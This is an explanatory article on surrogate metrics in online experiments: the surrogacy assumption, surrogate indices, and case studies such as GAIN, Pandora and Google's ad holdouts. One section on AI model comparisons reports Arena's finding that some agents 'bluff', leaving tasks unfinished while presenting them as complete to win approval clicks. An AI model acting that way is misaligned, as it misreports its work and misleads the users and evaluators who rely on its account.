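# Testing whether short-term metrics predict long-run outcomes, in online experiments and AI model comparisons

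## What a surrogate metric is and how it can mislead

A surrogate metric is a short-term measurement used in place of a long-run outcome that can't be observed until months or years after a decision. Online platforms use such metrics constantly. Suppose a social media company has written a new algorithm for choosing which posts appear at the top of a user's feed. It tests the algorithm on some of its users for seven days and counts their clicks, likes, comments and return visits. Then it has to decide whether to give the algorithm to everyone. The company cares about how many people will use the app on an average day six months later, but it has no data on that.

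Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, use this decision as their standard case. Their description of industry practice explains why the company does not simply wait for the long-run outcome. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. Waiting a little longer helps only a little, because users usually enter a test on a rolling basis, so on any given date the long-run outcome can be observed only for the earliest entrants. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that the choice of decision date therefore determines what fraction of the outcomes the company sees.

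### What the seven-day test measures

The test is a randomized experiment, or A/B test. The company randomly assigns each user to the old ranking (the control group) or the new one (the treatment group). Random assignment balances everything else between the groups, such as age, habits and free time. Apart from random noise, only the new ranking can then cause a difference between the groups, as *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains.

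The treatment effect is the average difference in users' outcomes that the new ranking causes, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, where $Y(1)$ is a user's outcome under the new ranking and $Y(0)$ is the same user's outcome under the old one. No user experiences both, so analysts estimate the effect by subtracting the control group's average outcome from the treatment group's.

Suppose each group has 500,000 users, and on day seven 40.0% of the control group and 40.3% of the treatment group open the app. The estimated effect is 0.3 percentage points. A different random split would have given a slightly different figure, so analysts report a 95% confidence interval, here roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in 95% of repeated experiments. Because this interval excludes zero, the result is called "statistically significant". But the interval covers only the effect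 on day seven. However many users are in the test, it leaves out the uncertainty in predicting the month-six effect from the day-seven effect.

A company may need a surrogate even when it can observe the outcome it wants. A subscription service knows at the end of a test which members have stayed, but Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, points out that most product changes move retention too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. The number of users required grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many users. Companies therefore use engagement as a surrogate, because it responds more strongly to product changes.

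Surrogates come in a few forms. An autosurrogate is the short-run version of the long-run outcome itself, such as activity in week one for activity in month six, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. A proxy metric is any single short-run measurement that may help predict the long-run outcome, such as clicks. A surrogate index combines several measurements into one prediction. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a school authority that wants to know whether smaller classes raise graduation rates but so far has only mathematics and reading scores. The authority uses older records to estimate how the graduation rate varies with each score. Suppose each extra point in mathematics is associated with an increase of 0.4 percentage points in the graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with an increase of 0.2. If smaller classes raise mathematics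 scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the graduation rate is forecast to rise by 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4 percentage points. In general, the index is $E[Y \mid S, X]$, the expected long-run outcome $Y$ of someone with surrogate values $S$ and characteristics $X$ recorded before the treatment.

### The surrogacy assumption

The school authority's sum is only right if smaller classes affect graduation through the two test scores and in no other way. This is the surrogacy assumption: once the surrogates are known, the long-run outcome no longer depends on the treatment. With $W$ for the group a person was in, Athey and colleagues write it as a conditional independence:

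$$W \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S, X$$

In practical terms, the same prediction formula has to hold in the treatment group and in the control group, as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) restates the condition for online experiments. (The formula must also carry over from the historical data to the new experiment, a separate condition called comparability.)

The idea comes from medicine. A trial that counts deaths needs many patients and many years, while tumour size or blood pressure can be measured much sooner. Researchers in the 1980s were willing to call a measurement a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the endpoint they cared about. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter definition, under which a test for "no effect" on the surrogate must also be a valid test for "no effect" on the true endpoint. To make this workable, Prentice required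 that the surrogate be related to the death rate, and that the death rate at any time be independent of the treatment, given the surrogate's history up to then.

A measurement is therefore a surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may work as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate for survival if one of the treatments has life-threatening side effects, because these can kill patients whether or not the tumour shrinks. Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows how demanding the rule is. To use a diagnosis of "advanced" cancer in place of death, researchers must define "advanced" broadly enough that women outside the definition have almost no risk of dying of the disease. The definition must also be narrow enough that women within it have the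 same risk whether or not they were screened.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial became the standard warning about surrogate metrics. Irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. The trial tested whether suppressing them prevents sudden death. It enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats had been shown to respond to a drug, and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). The investigators could not identify the mechanism behind the extra deaths, so choosing short-term measurements more carefully might not have caught the problem.

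### Why correlation is not enough

The same thing can happen to the company with the new ranking. Suppose it measures retention as the share of users still active after six months, and in its records each extra daily click is associated with 2 percentage points more retention. The new ranking adds 0.5 clicks per user per day, so the forecast is 2 × 0.5 = +1 point. But the new ranking also annoys users, perhaps because it favours misleading headlines, and this lowers retention by 3 points, separately from its effect on clicks. The true effect is 1 − 3 = −2 points.

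| | Old ranking | New ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average daily clicks | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Forecast retention | 60% | 61% |
| Actual retention | 60% | 58% |
| Actual retention of users with exactly 10 clicks | 60% | 57% |

The surrogacy assumption fails in the last row, because two users with the same number of clicks have different prospects depending on which ranking they saw. After seven days the company has only the first two rows. Clicks did rise, and users who click more do stay longer. A bigger test would make matters worse in one respect, by narrowing the interval around the wrong forecast. If the company measures the rise in clicks as 0.5 ± 0.05, its forecast runs from +0.9 to +1.1, far from the true effect of −2.

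Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for Surrogate End Points*, named the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, and the treatment still harms the outcome. They showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet the formal criteria statisticians had proposed. The paradox can arise when the surrogate is averaged across users. Suppose half of users click 10 times a day and have 70% retention, and the other half click twice a day and have 50% retention. A change raises the heavy users to 16 clicks and 72% retention, but drops the light users to no clicks and 20% retention. Average clicks rise from 6 to 8 while average retention falls from 60% to 46%, even though each user's retention depends only on clicks. A surrogate index fitted to the whole curve of retention against clicks would detect the fall.

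The 2 points per click also may not be an effect of clicking, since people with a lot of free time click more and stay longer. In the extreme case, clicks have no effect on retention, so the extra 0.5 clicks don't increase it, whether or not the new ranking annoys users. The surrogacy assumption fails here too, because someone who makes 10 clicks under the new ranking would have made 9.5 under the old one, and stays about as long as users who made 9.5 clicks under the old ranking.

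Taken strictly, the assumption is false in the company's case because the launch is permanent. The new ranking keeps affecting users for months after the seven days in which the company counted their clicks, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that such lasting treatments violate the classical condition. Some methods replace that condition with other assumptions about how effects develop. Platforms still use surrogates every day and mostly seem content with them, partly because they require less of a surrogate than Prentice did.

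### An accurate forecast or the right decision

A surrogate can be good in two senses that are easy to confuse. The first is unbiased estimation, which means that its forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average across many experiments. The second is decision agreement, which means that a company using the surrogate launches the same changes it would have launched using the long-run result.

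Whether a surrogate is biased doesn't determine whether it gets the sign of an effect right. If its forecasts are always half the true effect, they are badly biased but always have the right sign. If its forecasts are equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, their average error is zero, but they have the wrong sign half the time when the true effect is half a point in either direction.

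Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, applied both standards at Netflix. They used members' first 14 days to forecast the outcome's 63-day average, with an autosurrogate model that weights each day's value of the outcome. The average error was close to zero, and the forecast matched the 63-day result's statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day result, the forecast identified only 65% (the recall), so it missed about a third. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the forecast, the 63-day result confirmed 79% (the precision).

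Which standard matters depends on how the company uses the estimate. If it launches every change with a positive effect, it needs only the sign. If it has to weigh a gain in retention against lost advertising revenue, it also needs the size. Chou proposes a measure between these two, the sum of the true effects of all the changes a company would launch based on the metric. A wrong decision about a change with a large effect therefore lowers the total more than a wrong decision about one with a tiny effect.

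The practitioners whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together lean towards the decision standard. Their paper came out of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The organizers drafted a list of propositions from published evidence and their own experience, the group discussed and refined it, and the organizers then worked with the participants on the final wording. Most participants held that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, with reversals confined to a few known kinds of change. They also agreed that it is often hard to beat a simple autosurrogate. They mostly judged this by agreement on decisions, which the paper notes may be a lower bar than accuracy.

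This is expert consensus; nobody followed a random sample of product changes for six months each. The experience behind it is also selective, for reasons the participants gave. Teams tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, whether good or bad, and companies reserve long holdouts (groups of users kept without a change for a long time) for their most important launches. The participants suspected that the published literature has the opposite slant and overrepresents reversals, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper. The workshop is decent evidence of what usually happens in the tests that platforms run, but much weaker evidence of how often exceptions occur. Sigerson and colleagues list the lack of systematic data on this as an open problem.

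### Votes and "task done" clicks

Sigerson and colleagues remark that chatbots may pose a similar problem when the change being tested is to the language model rather than to a ranking. Public comparisons of AI models have the same problem. Arena's *How It Works* describes how a user of the website types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, votes for the one they prefer and only then sees the models' names. These votes feed into Arena's rankings. A vote records which answer the user preferred on reading it, but it stands in for whether the answer was true and whether acting on it helped, which the user may learn much later or never. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard that considers factual accuracy as well as preference, which suggests that votes alone didn't capture accuracy.

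Arena also collects approve and disapprove clicks for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The last click on a task decides whether Arena counts the task as a "confirmed success". The click is a surrogate for finished work that holds up, such as code that passes its tests, a spreadsheet with the right figures, or a document still in use a month later. In its own analysis, Arena found that some agents leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Bluffing can win approval without improving the work, just as misleading headlines can win clicks in a feed.

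Approval satisfies the surrogacy assumption only if approved work is equally sound whichever model produced it, and the same is true of rejected work. Suppose that users approve 80 of 100 tasks from one model and 90 of 100 from another, but 95% of the first model's approved tasks are really complete, compared with 80% of the second's. Leaving rejected tasks aside, the second model has more approvals (90 to 80) but fewer complete tasks (72 to 76).

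## Building a surrogate index from observational data

To build a surrogate index, a company needs records of users whose long-run outcomes it already knows. The company with the new feed ranking has many such records, because everyone who used the app a year ago has since either stayed or left. Before it fits a model to them, it has to decide what the index should predict, which users it should cover, and what decision it will inform.

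The outcome has to be specific enough to compute. "Retention at six months" could mean opening the app at least once in month six, or the average share of days active over all six months, and a treatment can affect the two differently. The size of the effect can also depend heavily on the time horizon. In the California job-training program described below, the effect on employment averaged 11.7 percentage points over the first year and a half, but 6.4 points over nine years.

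It is easy to build the index from the wrong population. A seven-day test enrolls only people who open the app during those seven days, so it includes nearly all daily users but perhaps a quarter of those who come once a month. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem because a change may affect the missing users differently. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) gives separate formulas for the effect among people in the experiment and the effect among people in the historical records.

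The effect the company needs to estimate depends on its decision. If it's going to launch the ranking permanently, it needs the effect of six months under the new ranking, whereas for a one-week promotion it would need the effect of one unusual week on outcomes six months later. The basic surrogate index suits the promotion better than the launch.

### Combining two datasets

Athey and colleagues' method uses two datasets. The experimental sample contains each user's group $W$ and surrogate values $S$, but not the long-run outcome $Y$, which hasn't happened yet. The historical sample contains $S$ and $Y$ for other users and doesn't need to record any treatment. Both can include characteristics $X$ from before the experiment, such as age or past activity. The surrogates and characteristics must be measured the same way in both datasets. If the historical sample records age only in ten-year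 bands, the analyst has to use those bands in the experimental sample too.

The analyst first uses the historical sample to estimate $h(s) = E[Y \mid S = s]$, the average outcome of users with surrogate values $s$. A linear regression will do, or a machine-learning model if there are many surrogates. The analyst then calculates $h(S_i)$ for every user $i$ in the experiment, in place of the outcome that nobody has observed, and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's:

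$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1} \hat h(S_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0} \hat h(S_i)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of users in the two groups. Suppose the company sorts users by their activity in week one:

| Activity in week one | Six-month retention in the old records | Share of control group | Share of treatment group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 40% | 35% |
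| Middle | 50% | 35% | 36% |
| High | 80% | 25% | 29% |

The control group's average index is 0.40 × 20 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.25 × 80 = 45.5%. The treatment group's is 0.35 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 + 0.29 × 80 = 48.2%. The estimated long-run effect is therefore 2.7 percentage points, all from users moving out of the "low" row, mostly into the "high" one.

The analyst can reach the same answer without predicting anyone's retention by using the surrogate score. This is the probability that a user in the experiment with surrogate values $s$ was in the treatment group, $\rho(s) = P(W = 1 \mid S = s)$. With equal groups, it is 35/(35 + 40) = 47% for low-activity users and 29/(29 + 25) = 54% for high-activity users. The analyst combines the score with the probability that a user with those values comes from the experiment rather than the historical records. The analyst then uses the two probabilities to weight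 each historical user so that the historical sample has the same mix of activity as the treatment group.

Suppose 50% of the historical users are low, 30% are middle and 20% are high. To match the treatment group, we weight these users by 35/50 = 0.70, 36/30 = 1.20 and 29/20 = 1.45, respectively. The weighted average of their actual retention is 48.2%, compared with 45.5% when we use weights that match the control group.

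With three activity levels, the two estimators agree exactly. With dozens of surrogates, each relies on fitted models, which can be wrong in different ways. A third estimator combines both approaches. Chen and Ritzwoller, who corrected an error in an earlier version of the theory, show that it is "doubly robust", meaning that only the outcome model or the probability models must be right. This protects only against badly fitted models. Athey and colleagues prove that all three estimators converge to the same wrong value if the assumptions behind the index are false.

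### What each assumption means on a platform

The treatment must be unconfounded, meaning that the groups differ only by chance after the analyst adjusts for the characteristics $X$. Random assignment guarantees this. If users had opted in to the new ranking, the keenest would probably have done so first, and the 35/36/29 split might reflect their keenness. The index would then show a gain of 2.7 points even if the ranking had no effect.

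The surrogacy assumption fails if the ranking affects retention in some way that week-one activity doesn't capture. If the other assumptions hold, the resulting error in a randomized test without covariates is

$$\tau - \tau_{\text{index}} = E\left[\,d(S)\,\frac{\rho(S)\,(1-\rho(S))}{p\,(1-p)}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect, $p$ is the share of users in the treatment group, and $d(s)$ is the difference in retention between treated and control users who have the same surrogate values $s$. The fraction is near zero if the surrogates almost give away which group a user was in, and near one if they hardly do. Most product changes shift behaviour only slightly, so on a platform it will usually be near one, and nearly all of the uncaptured effect ends up as error. In the example it averages 0.997. If the new ranking annoys people, so that treated users have 3 points lower retention at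 every level of activity, the true effect is about 2.7 − 3.0 = −0.3 points.

Adding surrogates can shrink $d(s)$. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses ad clicks to predict purchases. In the old data the ads were informative, so people who clicked were often interested in buying. A new clickbait ad gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Time spent on the seller's website would help distinguish the two kinds of click, though neither clicks nor time on the website is a valid surrogate alone.

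Comparability means that users with the same surrogate values $S$ and characteristics $X$ have the same distribution of outcomes $Y$ in both datasets. Formally, $G \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S, X$, where $G$ is the dataset a user belongs to. The historical records must also cover every surrogate value that occurs in the experiment. If some users open the app 60 times a day under the new ranking, but nobody in the records opened it more than 40 times a day, the index for those users is an extrapolation.

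On a platform, comparability can fail because the records come from another season or country, or because a competitor has arrived since. The damage depends on who was affected. In a randomized test without covariates, the error is

$$\tau - \tau_{\text{index}} = \sum_s \big[h_{\text{exp}}(s) - h_{\text{hist}}(s)\big]\,\big[P(s \mid W=1) - P(s \mid W=0)\big]$$

where $h_{\text{exp}}$ and $h_{\text{hist}}$ are the true retention curves in the experiment and in the old records. If a rival app has lowered retention by 5 points at every activity level, the index is 5 points too high for both groups, and the difference between them is still right. If the rival has mainly attracted heavy users, and lowered their retention from 80% to 65%, the true effect is 2.7 − 15 × 0.04 = 2.1 points.

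Athey and colleagues prove that a company with only these two datasets can't use them to test whether unconfoundedness, surrogacy and comparability all hold, because nobody in the data has both a recorded treatment and a recorded long-run outcome.

### Free time

The practitioners convened by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that platforms should expect an observational index to be biased by common causes of activity and retention, such as free time. In the example, retention is 30 points higher with each step up in activity. Suppose that half of this gap reflects free time, which a feed ranking can't increase. Then moving a user up one level adds only 15 points. The change moves a net 1% of users from low to middle and 4% from low to high, so the true effect is 0.01 × 15 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.35 points, half of the index's estimate.

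The company can reduce this error by including activity from before the test among the characteristics $X$, since people with a lot of free time were probably active then too. It would then compare users who were equally active before the test. But users' circumstances change, and someone who has just lost a job may become more active this week and stay more active for months. The media platforms at the workshop doubted they could ever remove this kind of confounding completely.

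A surrogate index can also mislead when the treatment affects different people from those who produce the correlation in the observational data. In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie describes a wage subsidy for young women in Jordan. Suppose some women always work, some never do, and some work only while an employer receives the subsidy. In social security records, most women who work at 23 and 24 still work at 30, so early employment looks like a good surrogate. But that correlation comes from the women who always work, while the subsidy changes employment only for women who stop when it ends. The index would predict a lasting gain even if the subsidy had no lasting effect.

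A platform could make the same mistake with notifications. Frequent visitors stay, but the extra visits from a notification may come only from people opening the app to clear the badge. McKenzie would be more confident in an index that uses several kinds of measurement and several rounds of data, including some from after the treatment has stopped.

If the historical records show who received the treatment, the analyst can use a method that doesn't require surrogacy. Suppose the company has offered the new ranking as an optional setting for a year. The people who chose it differ from those who didn't, but the analyst can use the randomized test to estimate how much of the short-run difference between them is due to selection. Using that estimate to correct the long-run difference requires all the unobserved confounding to run through the short-term outcomes, a condition Chen and Ritzwoller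 set out. This condition may also be false, but unlike surrogacy, it allows the ranking to affect retention other than through the short-term outcomes.

### A job-training program with nine years of data

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a program whose long-run effect was already known. In the late 1980s, California's Greater Avenues for Independence program (GAIN) helped welfare recipients find work, and researchers randomly assigned people to it or to a control group. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the program and 1,040 were in the control group. Over the next 36 quarters, the program raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

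Athey and colleagues tested whether an analyst could have found this result much sooner. They set aside Riverside's long-run outcomes and used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as historical data, ignoring who had been in the program there. They regressed average employment over nine years on people's characteristics and their employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters, then applied the fitted formula to Riverside.

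| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 (0.7) |
| 36 (the full nine years) | 6.4 | 5.8 (0.9) |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The autosurrogate in the middle column did badly because the program's effect shrank over time, and it needed more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the right answer. The index also worked for earnings. With six quarters of data, it estimated a gain of $239 a quarter, and the actual gain was $249.

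The index was also more precise than the experiment's own long-run estimate. According to the paper's abstract, using six quarters of employment data reduced standard errors by 35%. In the 2025 results, which add earnings and welfare receipt to the surrogates, the standard error falls by about half, from 1.2 points to 0.6.

Athey and colleagues had the actual Riverside outcomes, so they could also check the assumptions directly. With one quarter of surrogates, program participants' employment was still 5.2 points higher than that of control members with the same surrogate values and characteristics, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparability did fail at six quarters, since employment in Riverside was a statistically significant 1.1 points or so lower than among similar people in the other counties. The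 estimate may have stayed accurate because a gap that is the same for participants and control members cancels out when the two groups are compared.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one program, and the analysts could see the right answer when they judged that six quarters were enough. An analyst in 1990 would have had to choose between 1.1, 4.2 and 6.1 without knowing the answer. Athey and colleagues also calculated what the six-quarter data would imply without surrogacy, using only the fact that a person is either employed or not. The effect could then be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points. Nearly all of the estimate's apparent precision therefore comes from these assumptions.

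There is a partial check that doesn't require waiting for the final outcome. A company can build an index for retention at month two, wait until month two, and compare. McKenzie notes that in the GAIN data, an index based on six quarters closely tracked the program's measured effects two, three and four years after it began. Success at month two makes month six more believable, although a slow-acting harm could still appear in between. (Testing an index against many past experiments is a stronger check, for companies that have them.)

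### Why a narrow interval can miss the truth

The one-quarter GAIN estimate was 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, so its 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.5 to 1.7, but the actual effect was 6.4. An analyst looking only at the interval would have thought this was one of the most precise estimates in the table.

The interval is narrow because the index replaces each person's actual outcome with an average. In the retention example, a user either stays (100) or leaves (0), but the index gives every user 20, 50 or 80. These values vary much less, so the difference between the groups has a smaller standard error. If each group has 10,000 users, and the historical sample is so large that its error is negligible, the interval for the index is 2.7 ± 0.7, or 2.0 to 3.4. An interval based on the same users' actual retention would be about ± 1.4. If half the retention gap reflects free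 time, the true effect is 1.35, which is outside the index's interval.

If surrogacy and comparability hold, this extra precision is real, because the index leaves out variation unrelated to the treatment, such as that from users who quit because they lost their phones. If either assumption fails, the index may also leave out part of the treatment's effect, and the standard error doesn't account for that.

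Bad surrogates can look more precise than good ones. Sigerson and colleagues point out that intervals are especially narrow when the surrogates explain little of the variation in the long-run outcome. In the extreme case, a surrogate that predicts nothing gives every user the same index value, so the estimated effect and its standard error are both zero. A company comparing two candidate indices therefore shouldn't choose one just because its intervals are narrower. It would do better to report the interval together with estimates under a range of plausible biases, such as the effect if only half of each retention gap is causal.

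### The Pandora advertising experiment

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines how large the errors are when companies estimate causal effects from users' ordinary behaviour, by comparing such estimates with the results of an experiment. From June 2014 to April 2016, the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements its listeners heard. It set breaks at three, four or six per hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements in each, and gave each of the nine combinations to 1% of listeners. Another 10% formed a control group with the usual four breaks per hour, averaging 1.5 advertisements each. Listeners stayed in the same group for the whole 21 months, and the analysis covers almost 35 million people.

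The number of advertisements people heard varied less than planned, from 2.7 to 5.0 an hour, partly because Pandora didn't always have one to play and because the experiment covered only its mobile apps. Goli and colleagues therefore compared the average number heard in each randomly assigned group with that group's listening in the final month. One more advertisement per hour reduced listening time by 2.1%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points.

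They then tried to estimate the same effect without using the experiment's random assignment, from only the 18 million people in the control group. Those listeners also heard different numbers of advertisements, because advertisers wanted to reach some age groups and cities more than others.

| Method | Effect of one more advertisement per hour on listening time |
| --- | --- |
| Random assignment | −2.1% |
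| Simple regression | −3.5% |
| Regression adjusting for past listening, past advertisements, age and zip code | −6.3% |
| Instrumental variable based on advertisers' demand for each age group in each area | −11.5% |

The more sophisticated methods did worse. Goli and colleagues suspect that one cause was a limit on how often a listener could hear the same advertisement. People who listened for many hours reached this limit and then heard fewer advertisements per hour, which makes advertisements look more harmful than they are. Following the same listeners over time also overstated the harm, giving an estimate of −6.6%, compared with −2.3% in the experiment for a comparable set of people.

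For paid subscriptions, the observational estimates had the wrong sign. In the experiment, one more advertisement per hour raised the share of listeners with an ad-free subscription by about 0.145 percentage points. The simple regression showed a fall of 0.10 points, and adjusting for listeners' characteristics increased the fall to 0.145. These estimates could seem plausible, because listeners annoyed by ads might never form the habit that would lead them to subscribe.

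Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of advertisements on listening, whereas a surrogate index needs the relationship between early behaviour and later outcomes. But the regression behind an index also compares people with different habits, and it is accurate only if the recorded characteristics account for the other differences between them. Adjusting for such characteristics failed at Pandora, despite millions of listeners and good records of their past behaviour. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, found something similar across 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. Neither of the two observational methods they tried performed well, even with over 5,000 features describing the users and experiments. These results are good evidence that adding more control variables won't reliably fix an index. They are weaker evidence about how often an index leads to a wrong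 launch decision, since a forecast can be three times too large and still have the right sign. For companies with enough past experiments, fitting the surrogate to those is usually better.

### When the treatment continues after the test

A permanent launch violates the surrogacy assumption even if the company can remove all confounding. In the Pandora experiment, the effect of advertisements grew for more than a year. A 1% increase in advertisements reduced listening time by about 0.02% early in the experiment and 0.07% by the end. Two people who each listened for 20 hours in the first month, one with extra advertisements and one without, have the same surrogate value. But the person with extra advertisements is likely to listen less in the long run, because those advertisements continue for another 20 months.

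Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, describe this as a confusion between two effects. If a test lasts until period $T_E$ and the company cares about period $T$, a permanent launch has the effect

$$E\big[Y_T(1,\dots,1) - Y_T(0,\dots,0)\big]$$

where the sequence in brackets records whether the treatment was on (1) or off (0) in each period. The standard index estimates the effect of a treatment that stops at $T_E$:

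$$E\big[Y_T(\underbrace{1,\dots,1}_{T_E},0,\dots,0) - Y_T(0,\dots,0)\big]$$

The two can differ greatly. Suppose that under the old ranking, a user's active days next month are on average 2 + 0.8 times their active days this month, so an average of 10 days stays at 10. If the new ranking lowers the constant from 2 to 1.8, the treatment group averages 9.8 days after a one-month test, an effect of −0.2.

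An index fitted to records from the old ranking would forecast that the gap shrinks by a fifth each month, to −0.07 in month six. An autosurrogate would forecast −0.2. The index's forecast is correct if the company turns the new ranking off after the test. If the new ranking stays, 80% of the previous month's gap carries over each month and users lose another 0.2 days. The effect is then −0.36 in month two and −0.74 in month six, about eleven times the index's forecast.

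Huang and colleagues' solution, the longitudinal surrogate model, uses the experiment to estimate how behaviour develops under each version of the product. For the treatment and control groups separately, the analyst fits one formula that predicts users' surrogates at the end of the test from their surrogates before it (the "pivot index"), and another that predicts the outcome in the same way. To forecast month six from a one-month test, the analyst applies the pivot index five times, feeding each month's predicted surrogates into the next, and then applies the outcome formula once. In the example this gives −0.74, because the treatment group's data contain the 1.8.

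The model needs its own versions of the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. Longitudinal surrogacy requires the current surrogates to capture everything relevant about the past. A user with nine active days this month must have the same prospects whether they had fifteen last month or three. A company can partly check this by testing whether last month's activity still helps to predict next month's once the formula includes this month's. If it does, last month's activity should be added to the surrogates. Comparability requires the relationship between one month and the next to be the same in month six as in month one.

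Huang and colleagues tested the model on two long experiments at the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users. They forecast the later periods using only the early ones, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. On average, the bias was 59.8% smaller than with two simpler methods, one of which assumed that the effect stays constant, and the mean squared error was no larger. These are only two experiments on one platform, but they tested the kind of change that companies launch.

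The assumption about time is the most likely to fail. Users may click on a new feature out of curiosity for a week and then ignore it, or take months to notice a gradual decline in quality. Pandora's listeners may have needed time to realize they were hearing more ads, and Pandora phased in the increase over six weeks to avoid startling them. A model fitted to the first month would have estimated the response to a small increase that listeners had barely noticed, and then repeated that estimate twenty times.

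## Measuring the long-run effect directly

To find out whether a month-six forecast is right, a company has to keep some users on the old version until month six. It then has data on people whose treatment and long-run outcome are both known, which the data behind a surrogate index lack. The participants convened by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that any platform needs at least some long experiments to validate a surrogate index. Even a few are useful, because if an index forecasts a gain of 1 point and the six-month result is clearly a loss of 2, the company knows not to rely on it for that kind of change. One accurate forecast is much weaker evidence that the index works, since it may be luck.

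### Holdouts for one feature or a whole team

The simplest long experiment is a single-feature holdout. The company launches a feature to nearly everyone, keeps it from about 1% of users chosen at random, and compares the two groups several months later. *Don't be a Holdout holdout* (2022), a guide from Statsig, which sells testing software, gives an example from Facebook. A test invited people watching a game streamer's video to join the streamer's community. After four weeks, more people had joined communities, but the main business metrics hadn't moved. The team launched the feature anyway and kept a small holdout. After four months, comparison with the holdout showed a double-digit percentage gain.

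A team can also withhold all its new features from a group of users, called a holdout. According to Statsig, most product teams on Facebook's core app do this with 1–5% of users, chosen at the start of each half-year. After six months, each team measures the combined effect of its features, releases the holdout and picks a new one.

The combined effect of launched features is often smaller than the sum of their effects in separate tests. In Statsig's illustration, ten features that each seem to add 2% to revenue may add only 12% together. Some features take business from each other. The separate estimates for launched features are also too high on average, because teams choose which features to launch based on good results that are partly luck. Datadog, another vendor, points out that a holdout avoids this "winner's curse" because it measures all the launched features at once.

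A team-level holdout is an easy way to check a surrogate, but it tests only the combined forecast for all the team's features. If the forecasts based on the index add up to a gain of 3 points and the gain measured against the holdout is 1, the forecasts were too high overall, but the team can't tell which ones. The features also differ in age, so those launched last month have had little time to take effect.

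Holdouts are expensive to maintain. Engineers must keep the old version of the product working, and if it breaks unnoticed, the company compares the new features with a faulty product. Statsig recommends checking it about once a month. Users in the holdout also miss out on improvements. In one of Facebook's most expensive holdouts, users don't see advertisements. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used that holdout as a ready-made long experiment on how advertising affects users' welfare.

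### How Google measured what users had learned

A holdout measures the total effect of a change, which combines its immediate effect with the effect of what users learn over months of exposure. Google needed to separate the two for its search ads. Adding an ad to the results page immediately brings in more clicks, but if the ads are poor, users gradually learn to ignore them ("ads blindness"). Good ads can make users more willing to click ("ads sightedness").

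If the gap between treatment and control changes over three months, learning may not be the only cause. The immediate effect also changes with the season and with updates to the ad system, and these changes can be larger than the learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it "basically impossible" to adjust for these changes with a model, so they changed the experiment instead.

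Their first design adds a "post-period", in which both groups get the same version of the page after months of different treatment. Any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the users experienced earlier. (Google also gives both groups the same page before the test, to check that they start out alike.) The drawback is that analysts learn nothing until the treatment ends.

The second design gives results along the way. Each day, Google randomly draws a fresh group from a large pool of users who normally see the control page, and shows them the treatment page for that day only. The fresh group and the long-term treatment group then see the same page on the same day, and differ only in their history. Here is an invented example in which the treatment is more ads:

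| Group | Ads over the past three months | Ads today | Ad clicks per 100 searches today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Usual number | Usual number | 10.0 |
| Fresh daily group | Usual number | More | 11.8 |
| Long-term treatment | More | More | 11.1 |

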